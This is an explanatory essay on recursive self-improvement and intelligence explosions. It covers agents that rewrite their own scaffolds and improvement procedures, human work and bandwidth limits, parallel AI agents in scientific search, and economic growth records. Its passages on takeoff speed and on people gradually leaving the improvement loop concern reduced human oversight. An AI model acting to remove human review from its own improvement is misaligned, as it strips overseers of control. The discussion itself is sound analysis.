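By Yudkowsky's account, Eurisko's improved heuristics produced a few more improvements and then the process stalled, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought the program's search was too weak and that each level offered only a limited number of opportunities, which it soon used up. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of everyday knowledge. The two men disagreed about what Eurisko lacked, but neither thought it needed still more access to its own code.

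### What AI systems can edit

Current AI models can't rewrite their own minds the way a programmer rewrites code. A large model has billions of weights or more, and none of them is labeled with what it does. Developers change the weights by training, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to huge numbers of them so that the model's outputs score better. An AI can write the training code and choose the data, but it would then be training a successor rather than editing itself line by line.

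Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system needs an adequate description of its own relevant structure before it can modify itself completely. They find no evidence that current models have one, but they present this as an assessment of today's designs, not a mathematical result. One project they describe alters weights directly by applying evolutionary operations to a small set of added weights, a method closer to breeding than to programming.

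AI systems can more easily edit their scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and controls the order of its work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats improving the model and improving the scaffold as separate branches of research. An agent that edits only its scaffold is much like the searcher who writes scripts. It can improve its methods and tools, but the model, which does most of the thinking, stays the same.

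*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a coding agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash could improve its own scaffold in ten rounds. In each round, the agent looks for weaknesses in its code, proposes seven improvements and builds each in a separate copy. It then compares the copies and combines the compatible ideas into a new version, which replaces the old one if automatic checks show that it runs properly. The agent never receives benchmark results for any version.

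The original agent solved 60.0 percent of 60 programming tasks. After the ten rounds, it solved 85.6 percent, averaged over three runs that took about five hours each. Its scores on two other sets of tasks rose from 64.0 percent to 73.3 percent and 69.3 percent. The model's weights, the checks, and the procedure for proposing and combining changes stayed fixed throughout.

In the one run that Ren and colleagues examined round by round, the first accepted version raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. Four later versions added only 5.0 points in total, and the other five rounds changed nothing. If each gain had been a constant fraction of the one before, that fraction would have been about 0.19, almost the same as the self-optimizing compiler's feedback factor of 0.2. The comparison is rough, because scores fell twice and can't exceed 100 percent.

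In a run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a more established starting scaffold, scores kept rising in later versions. The first accepted version solved one more task than the original, the third solved four more than the first, and the sixth solved two more than the third. With only 60 tasks, differences this small could be noise, but the run shows that gains need not run out early.

A higher score on programming tasks doesn't prove that an agent has become better at improving itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their agents rewrote their own code over 80 rounds, and the best score on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. When the original agent made all the changes instead, the gains tapered off quickly. The improved agents were therefore better at making further improvements, so part of their gain can be used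 to produce more gains.

Some of the gain may apply only to the tasks the system practices on. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build on partly by their benchmark scores. When Ren and colleagues ran it on their 60 tasks, it reached 86.7 percent on those tasks but did slightly worse than the original agent on the other two sets. The improvements carried over better in the 2025 experiment, where an agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in a different benchmark, compared with 14.2 percent for the original.

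The Darwin Gödel Machine still relied on a hand-written procedure for deciding what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too, much as Lenat had done with heuristics. The agents added to it a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance. When the agents had to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, their median score rose from 0 to 0.71, but it stayed at 0 in runs where the procedure was fixed. Part of this rise is trivial, since the original agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. But procedures developed in runs on paper review and robotics also produced better agents for grading mathematics, where the original procedure had achieved almost nothing.

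Even these agents could not change the model's weights, the tasks or the scoring, and in the main experiments people also fixed the rule for choosing which agent to build on. The researchers write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Changing the weights would require adding the training of a new model to the loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that to future work because of the computing power it takes. Even without it, one of their runs on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

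## Continuous operation, speed and copying

A search engine answers within a second, at any hour, for millions of people at once. But it does nothing toward improving the searcher until she types her next query, so her loop stops whenever she does. Saying that a machine "works around the clock" can run together four separate properties:

- Running without pause, meaning that the system needs no sleep or breaks.
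- Serial speed, which is how fast it gets through steps that have to follow one another.
- The number of copies that can work at the same time.
- Initiative, meaning that it starts the next step without a person's prompt.

An improvement loop can run continuously only if the system running it needs no rest and can start work without an instruction. A search engine meets the first requirement but not the second, because it runs a search only when someone enters a query.

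### How many hours a person can work

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommends that adults sleep at least seven hours a night. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited some healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. These participants' scores on tests of attention and memory fell about as far as scores do after one or two nights without sleep, though the participants felt only slightly sleepy.

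Attention runs out much sooner. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Anders Ericsson and colleagues found in 1993 that the best violin students at a Berlin academy practiced alone for about three and a half hours a day, and suggested that people can sustain about four hours of such practice a day. People can do other kinds of work for longer, but John Pencavel calculated in 2014 that British munitions workers in the First World War produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one.

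If the searcher does four hours of demanding work on five days a week, her loop runs for 20 of the week's 168 hours. A machine that never stopped would run 8.4 times as long, which is a big advantage but all that it gains from not resting.

### How fast a person can exchange information with her tools

Adults read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies. They type more slowly, at an average of 52 words a minute among the 168,000 volunteers in a 2018 study by Vivek Dhakal and colleagues.

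Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure many such activities in bits per second. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The typist therefore works at about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded takes in the scrambled cube at about 12 bits per second, and a memory champion takes in a shuffled deck of cards at about 18. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second.

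The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English and 39 for speech. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the brain-interface company Paradromics puts the limit at less than 50 bits per second.

Some people object that a person with photographic memory must take in information much faster. Zheng and Meister reply with the case of an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly memorized 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) summarizes a different objection from the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei. He called the findings on conscious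 tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

Sauerbrei's objection hardly applies to how fast the searcher can instruct her tools and take in their results, because she does both consciously. It does apply to how fast she thinks. If Yudkowsky is right that most of the work of thinking is hidden, her brain may process far more than 10 bits per second on the way to an idea. The rate also doesn't measure an idea's value, since a "yes" that carries a single bit can determine what a laboratory does for a year.

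Engelbart had made a similar point about bandwidth in 1962. He wrote that a person's entire effect on the world comes essentially from what he can transmit through his "limited motor channels", and that the information he works from arrives through "limited sensory channels". He proposed using tools and methods to break a large problem into steps small enough for a person to take one at a time, rather than widening the channels.

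Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, a press release on Zheng and Meister's work, suggests that the brain would communicate through a brain-computer interface at the same 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only choices that change the outcome. Pressing a key harder does not change the text, so an interface that recorded the extra force would collect more data without helping anyone write faster. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit. If so, an interface would help people who type slowly or cannot type at all, but would do little for someone who already types about as fast as she can compose.

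### What 950 agents did in 21 hours

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had made a discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company had set up a research group that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries.

The scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents worked on this for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20. An agent noticed that the gene for one enzyme sat beside a long series of DNA repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system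 that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Copies are useful for this search because experts can't keep up with the data. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. A human expert can spot those, but the databases double in size every four years.

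The 950 agents ran for at most 21 hours each, or 19,950 agent-hours in total. That equals about ten working years of 2,000 hours each, though some agents may have run for only part of the time. Together they used about 210 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, or roughly 221,000 per agent. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 221,000 tokens in about 75 minutes. The agents may have spent many of the remaining hours waiting for other programs or not running at all.

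An agent-hour is also not equivalent to an hour of human work. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person would need five and a half working years to read 210 million tokens, but no expert would read that much text to do this job. According to The Express Tribune, Anthropic presented the search as a sign that agents could shorten analyses that might normally take weeks or months. If one person could have done the search in three months, or about 500 hours, each agent-hour replaced a minute and a half of her work. The evaluator METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, so a 21-hour run does not show that an agent can do a task that takes a person 21 hours.

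How much people guided the work is unclear, because Anthropic's accounts differ. Anthropic announced that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report's description of a second phase, after the search, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as crediting the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

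Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, disputes who found the system first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he said the announced finding matched that work. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them.

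These doubts don't change the evidence about copying, since hundreds of agents did divide up a search that would have taken one agent far longer. But they weaken the case as evidence of initiative, and even on Anthropic's account, people chose the family of enzymes and asked for unusual ones. The discovery also didn't improve Claude, so it won't make the next search faster.

Copies of an AI agent can divide up a search when checking one candidate does not depend on the result for another. *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and two partners had 1,946 agents look for leads in data from mouse brain cells, which took 32 minutes. The leads still need laboratory tests, which extra agents do not speed up. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, 950 copies would finish it only about ten times as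 fast as one agent, while a single agent that was 950 times as fast at everything would finish it in 1/950 of the time.

### Whether the loop has to run all day

Suppose an improvement loop runs for only 8 hours in every 24. In the rate equation, dA/dt = c·A^r, this divides the constant c by three but does not change the returns exponent r. With r = 2, a loop that would have reached its vertical asymptote in two years takes six. The feedback factor k also stays the same, because it compares one round with the next regardless of how long each takes. A loop that would have exploded therefore still does, but later, and one that would have died out takes longer to reach the same ceiling.

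The exception is a loop whose gains shrink while it is idle. Suppose a day's practice makes the searcher 1 percent better at a skill, and a day without practice makes her half a percent worse. If she practices daily, she doubles her skill in about ten weeks. If she practices every third day, the two idle days cancel the gain. Breaks can therefore decide whether her loop grows at all, whereas software does not get worse at its job while it is switched off.

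People can also keep a loop running by working in shifts. Three people who each work eight hours cover the whole day, or 21 hours of it if each shift spends an hour on the handover. Losing information in the handover is a bigger problem than losing that time. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23 percent after nine hospitals taught their junior doctors a standard way of handing over patients. The handovers took no longer than before, so the doctors had apparently been leaving out important information.

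Handing over a half-finished idea is probably harder than handing over a patient, because much of what the first person knows about the idea is not in her notes. James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus found in 2003 that software changes involving more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes at one site. If shifts delayed work as much, a team that worked three times as many hours would be only 1.2 times as fast. But distance and the larger number of people also slowed those changes, so a team in one building should do better.

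Some gains are also easier to hand over between shifts than others. The next searcher can use a better script, but she won't have the skill at judging sources that the previous searcher learned during her shift.

### Copying a mind and training a person

Every new London taxi driver has to spend years learning the streets, even though thousands of drivers already know them. Training a second person takes about as much work as training the first, and the second may be worse at the job. A developer who has trained an AI model can copy its weights as a file, and each copy starts with everything the model learned in training. The developer can therefore give every copy the same improvement, whereas a person has to teach others what she has learned.

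Copying can also avoid losing information in a handover. An agent can pass the text it is working from to another copy word for word, including its failed attempts. This works only while the model can process all of the text at once. On longer jobs the agent has to rely on summaries and can lose information, much as a tired doctor does at the end of a shift.

Each copy of an AI model needs chips to run on. When Anthropic had Claude design proteins that bind to chosen targets, it gave the models up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Copies of one model probably also share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may miss something that a more varied group of people would notice.

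A person cannot even divide her attention in this way. Meister told Scientific American that it is still an open question why the brain can do only one thing at a time. A searcher who wants to pursue two lines of thought at once needs a second person or a tool to think about one of them.

### Pace and form

A need for sleep and a need for prompts affect growth differently, even if they take up the same number of hours at first. Suppose the first round of a loop takes 24 hours of running time and each later round takes half as long as the last, so all the rounds together take 48 hours. If the loop needs no prompts but runs only eight hours a day, it finishes every round by the end of the sixth day. If it can run day and night but must wait eight hours for a person's prompt after every round, it finishes the tenth round after about 120 hours and the twentieth after about 200. From then on it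 never completes more than three rounds a day.

Sleep changes only the pace of growth, because any number of short rounds of improvement can fit into a working day. Waiting for a prompt sets a minimum time for each round, which rules out growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, but not faster-than-exponential growth.

A person can remove the wait between rounds by telling an agent to keep going, and a timer could start the next round. Choosing a worthwhile next step is harder. Lenat's Eurisko ran overnight, but he had to weed out its mistakes in the morning. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* predicts that the models would do even better if expert designers commented on intermediate results. Waiting a few hours for such comments may well be worth it when a round takes a week, but the same wait would take up nearly all the time if a round took a minute.

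Serial speed and the number of copies affect only the pace of progress as long as they stay fixed. If thinking were the only step that took time, a mind that thinks 100 times as fast would reach a two-year asymptote in about a week, but r would be the same. In Jones's equation, with the illustrative values used earlier, replacing one researcher with 950 makes progress about 170 times as fast and leaves r at 0.5.

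Speed and the number of copies can both change the form of growth if each improvement raises them further. Speed does this for Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers, as does the number of copies in Jones's equation when AI systems supply the labor. A person's neurons do not speed up when her search tools improve, and raising and educating another researcher takes two decades. She can add research labor much faster by using AI agents.

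## Where to draw the boundary: a person, an organization or a civilization

A company's engineers can improve its search engine every year, so that users find things faster without any effort of their own. This is self-improvement only if the system includes the engineers as well as the user and the software. Writers on intelligence explosions have drawn the boundary around one person, around a company with its computers, and around civilization. Some of those who draw it around civilization conclude that an explosion began long ago.

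### Whose work improves the system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to sort such cases in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, rephrases this as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

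A person with a search engine is far from the crossover. She contributes something to the search engine's improvement, because search companies use people's clicks to adjust their rankings. But she is one of billions of users, and the engineers decide what to do with the clicks.

Even the search company may be far from the crossover. In the post's example, Google makes finding things online 10 percent faster. If its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working day on searches, or a couple of minutes, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of the day, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this feedback would never take off through search alone, since even instant searches would save the employees only 0.5 percent of their time. The post says only that it would take a while. The post then imagines a Google that also organizes its employees' thoughts,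 plans their meals and drives their cars. A 10 percent improvement in all of these might make the employees almost 10 percent more productive, and the company would have reached the crossover.

Reaching the crossover does not guarantee that progress speeds up. The information researcher Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adapts an equation of Bostrom's that separates a system's own work from everyone else's:

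dI/dt = (a·I + b) / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, a·I is the work it puts into improving itself, and b is the work that outsiders put in. R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard the system is to improve. The crossover comes when a·I exceeds b.

Suppose a is 1, b is 9 and the system starts with an intelligence of 1, so that outsiders do nine-tenths of the work. If R stays at 10, the system improves by 1 unit a year at the start and by 1.8 units a year when it reaches the crossover at 9. After that, its growth looks more and more exponential. Benthall objects that R may rise as the system gets more intelligent, because the system makes the easy improvements first. If R is 10 times I, the system still reaches the crossover at 9, but by then it improves by only 0.2 units a year, and the rate keeps falling toward 0.1. The system ends up doing nearly all the work on itself, but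 it improves far more slowly than when outsiders did most of the work.

Benthall also argues that no system can get far by rewriting itself alone. A system that makes predictions, for example, can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. After that, it needs better data and hardware from its surroundings. Self-rewriting therefore has limits, though a system might improve enormously before reaching them. This means the boundary problem applies to AI too. Even a model that is good at rewriting its own software depends on the people who make chips, unless we count them as part of the system.

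### Otto's notebook

We can't use the crossover to decide where to draw the boundary, because whether a system reaches it depends on where the boundary is. If we include everyone who works on search engines, chips and power stations, the system reaches the crossover automatically, since nobody is left outside to help it. So we need some other reason to count something as part of the system.

*The extended mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), gives such a reason for certain tools. In its example, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the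 address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If an otherwise identical Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would go to the wrong street, although nothing in his brain was different.

This rests on the principle that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside. Players of the video game Tetris can rotate a falling block by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds including the time to choose the button, or by imagining the rotation, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players often press the button to see whether the block will fit, so the rotation on the screen replaces one they would otherwise do in their heads.

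Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it, can always get at it easily and believes what he reads in it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this matters. They thought the internet would probably fail several of these tests, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Clark later said in *Memento's Revenge* that mobile access to Google would fail because people do not automatically believe what they find.

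A search engine might therefore count as part of a searcher's mind by this standard if she stopped checking its results. But she would become worse at improving herself, because choosing good advice on how to learn depends on doubting some of what she finds.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a tool does not become part of a mind just by interacting closely with it. They think Clark repeatedly makes this mistake, and they illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are also closely coupled to the muscle, but they are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that it must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of ink on paper, does not come from social convention, and that it must work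 the way processes in brains do.

Clark replies by imagining Martians whose memories are stored images of printed words. He says we would count those images as part of a Martian's mind, even though the words in them get their meaning from convention. He also doubts that everything inside the brain works the same way. Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling is not enough by itself, but Clark's case rests on what the notebook does for Otto, and the joke about the pencil does not refute that.

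Suppose Clark is right and a search engine does become part of the searcher's mind. Engineers who improve the engine's ranking then improve her mind, but her mind has not improved itself. This would be self-improvement only if her mind included the engineers too, and the extended-mind argument gives little reason to include them. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs might partly reside in another person, such as a spouse, a secretary or a waiter who remembers a regular customer's tastes. They say this depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and access. The searcher relies on the engineers, but she has no access to them and doesn't know their names.

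The size of the gains also doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn. If a first gain of 10 percent leads to further gains with a feedback factor of 0.2, the total is 12.5 percent, whether the gain is in her mind or in a tool she uses. Otto can rewrite any page of his notebook whenever he likes, but nobody expects that to cause an intelligence explosion.

*Extended Cognition and the Internet* suggests putting an online system at the center and treating people as its extension, rather than the reverse. Search fits this description fairly well. The search company's software shows results to billions of people, records which ones they choose, and uses those choices to rank pages better for the next person. This larger system contributes much more to its own improvement than any one user does.

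### Companies as self-improving systems

Sebastian Benthall argued for treating organizations this way in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. He defines an organization as a group of people who coordinate with one another, together with the computers they use. Many organizations pursue their goals far more effectively than any individual could. They also work on their own abilities, for example by raising money to buy computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research. He concludes that the world already contains superhuman intelligences that improve themselves.

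Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had told Benthall that he did not count organizations as superhuman. He used the word for something at least as good as people at almost every skill, including mathematics, social manipulation and composing music, and he thought no organization was like that. Organizations also share the limits of the people in them, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

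Benthall answered that we should judge an organization only by the skills that matter for its goals, and few organizations need to compose music. He could have set an even lower bar for an intelligence explosion, since the only skill a system needs for that is improving itself. He also pointed out that many organizations already have warehouses full of computers.

That second answer is weaker. The warehouse adds to what an organization can do, but if people have to decide what the computers should work on and make sense of the results, they still do so with ordinary human brains. Adding people does not remove the limit either. Commenters on Benthall's post objected that companies suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow, the problem described by the stepping-on-toes effect in Jones's equation. One of them replied that organizations rule the world anyway. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes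 Bostrom as thinking that organizations as a whole are very hard to improve, since people put a vast amount of effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year.

The technologist Ramez Naam had made a similar argument to Benthall's in 2010, and Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam at length. Naam calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence because its chips help its engineers design the next ones, and he says the same of Google. But he points out that Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all growing by a smaller percentage each year, as were most large technology companies. He concludes that a system can be superhuman and improve itself without runaway growth, because other forces slow it as it gets bigger.

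But revenue is a poor measure of intelligence, because a company that already sells to nearly everyone will grow slowly even if its engineers get better at their work every year. Naam's examples do show that being "superhuman" and "self-improving" is not enough for an explosion, as the equations also imply, but we can't infer the returns exponent inside Intel from those examples.

### Civilization as the system

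A company still depends on people outside it. It buys electricity, hires people whom others taught, and uses science it did not fund. Tim Tyler's essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* avoids this problem by drawing the boundary around humanity and its machines.

Tyler thinks Good defined the explosion too narrowly. He argues that an explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify the way it works, so there is no need to wait for a machine that surpasses every person. People and computers together already do this. Programmers once wrote machine code and managed every byte of memory by hand, and software now does most of that for them. Tyler doesn't think individual people have to get smarter for this to continue, because networks of people and machines design computers, and both the machines and the networks are improving. He traces the process back through language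 and tool use to the first brains, which let animals simulate an action before risking it.

He also predicts no sudden acceleration when people finally drop out of the loop, because they will leave gradually. Machines will write most of the code, people will review it, and the reviews will become rarer as confidence grows.

Progress can speed up suddenly even if people leave the work gradually. If the tools are extremely fast, the pace depends almost entirely on the share of the work that people still do. Halving this share every year would double the pace every year, which is steady exponential growth. If the share instead falls by one percentage point a year, starting from 10 percent, the pace rises by only 11 percent in the first year but doubles in the year the share falls from 2 percent to 1. A year later, no human work is left to limit it. Tyler's prediction depends on how reviews become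 rarer, and the essay gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, also treats civilization as the system that improves itself, but he thinks it does so slowly. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the conclusions of Chollet's 2017 essay on why he thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible. Chollet writes that recursive expansion of intelligence is already happening at the level of civilization and that it "progresses at a roughly linear pace" because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions that oppose the change. In another essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress has been linear even though scientists build on past results and their number has grown exponentially. He expects that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate in the same way.

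Chollet argues that intelligence does not belong to a brain in isolation. Children who grow up without human culture never develop ordinary human abilities, so he thinks it makes little sense to imagine a single mind setting off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that if a system behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way when seen from outside, it matters little to the argument whether it is one agent or a hundred. He also suggested that children may need culture simply because nearly all children have always had it, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without it.

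Yudkowsky's best example is the game of Go. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and no one could reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days, without using any human games. Yudkowsky adds that humanity also taught itself, since it had no outside teacher. Since a self-contained system surpassed centuries of collective work on Go in three days, he sees no reason to assume that the rest of civilization's knowledge is different in kind.

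Results come faster in Go than in many other subjects, because its fixed rules let a computer play out a game and determine the winner in a fraction of a second. A chemist can't find out whether a drug works by reasoning alone. Much of what civilization knows came from experiments, harvests and wars that took time, and a system learning similar things would also have to wait for results. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that the boundary can shrink a great deal for subjects that a computer can simulate, but weaker evidence for other subjects.

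The most recent version of the social view comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that each earlier intelligence explosion came from a new kind of group that could think together, rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than anyone lives. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what they did for the wider economy, and the system he worked in was in that sense more intelligent than he was.

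They think AI continues this series. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three coauthors found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate as they work, using different points of view to check one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Models also develop this pattern when training rewards only correct answers. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next explosion to come from billions of people and even more AI agents working together, with intelligence "growing like a city", and they say that in a real sense it is already here.

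The experiments are about how one model reaches an answer, so they do not show that a society of people and agents is improving itself at an increasing rate. The paper also gives no growth rates for the explosions it lists. Someone could accept that good thinking is social and still expect people to have no part in it. If a model does better by staging a debate, one company can run a million such debates in its own data centers. Together they would be a society in the paper's sense, but also a single system in Yudkowsky's sense.

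### What the records of growth show

Vinding argues that even if a million times as many agents started working on software tomorrow, the supply of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. If so, whether intelligence can explode is much the same question as whether the economy can, and there is some data on the economic question.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied world population over the last million years. He assumed that every person is equally likely to come up with a new idea, that everyone can use it, and that better technology lets the land feed more people. More people therefore have more ideas, which support more people. If the population doubles, its percentage growth rate should also double, so r is 2 in the rate equation.

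For most of history the data fit this surprisingly well. In the estimates Kremer used, the population was 170 million in the year 1 and took more than a thousand years to double. In the second half of the twentieth century it took less than forty years to double from 2.7 billion. Kremer also compared places that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, but with so few cases other explanations also fit, such as differences in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

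So humanity as a whole grew faster than exponentially for a very long time, which the searcher can't do. The theory explains this growth without any change to people's brains. Better technology led to more people, who invented more technology. In Jones's equation, this is the case in which the number of researchers rises with the level of technology.

Population growth did not keep accelerating. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of almost the same form to two thousand years of population data and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent, because people in richer countries had fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer increased the number of inventors as quickly.

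The early figures are also largely guesswork. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that they are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. Hanson favors the jumps, and in a 2008 article he divided history into periods of exponential growth. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. In his version r is 1 most of the time, but on a few occasions the growth rate rises by a factor of 60 or more. Either way, the claim that civilization improves at a linear pace is hard to reconcile with its record over thousands of years.

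Chollet has a better case for recent science and technology. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1971, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers, or about 14 percent more for each doubling. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

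That figure already includes whatever help the engineers got from faster computers, since engineers in 2014 had much better ones than engineers in 1971. The growing difficulty of improving chips was easily enough to cancel the feedback of 0.012 implied by Yudkowsky's guess about Intel. Moore's law stayed exponential because the industry kept hiring. Chip sales paid for much of the research, so better chips did lead to more researchers, but through customers rather than through the engineers' own computers. The loop is therefore considerably stronger if the boundary includes the customers than if it includes only the laboratory.

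Bloom and his coauthors found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole, where they estimated that research productivity had halved about every 13 years. But Teresa Fort and four coauthors reported in 2025 that American companies now get more patents per researcher than they used to, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality ones. They attribute the disappointing growth mostly to other changes in companies' output. If they are right, ideas may not be getting harder to find across the economy. However, patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, and the result for chips is based on transistor counts instead.

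Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, which is close to what Chollet says about science. If he is right, percentage growth per researcher has fallen partly because growth is being measured as a percentage. But the number of researchers has grown so much that the amount each one adds has fallen too.

Whether progress is linear can depend on the units used to measure it. In computer chess, each doubling of computing power has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so a series of programs whose speed grows exponentially improves linearly in rating. Tyler and Chollet could both be describing progress correctly, in different units.

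### Fast compared with whom

One reply to Tyler is that an explosion has to be fast for somebody. Rusting is oxidation, like burning gunpowder, but it is too slow to be an explosion. Bostrom classifies the takeoff of a superintelligence as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days). *Superintelligence 6* explains that these categories matter because the speed of a takeoff determines what people could do in response.

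By that standard, most of history was not explosive. Hanson's doubling times imply that over a seventy-year lifetime, the economy grew by about 0.02 percent in the hunting era, 5 to 6 percent in the farming era and about 25-fold in the industrial era. Even if growth followed Kremer's faster-than-exponential curve, it could have been too slow for a medieval farmer to notice in a lifetime.

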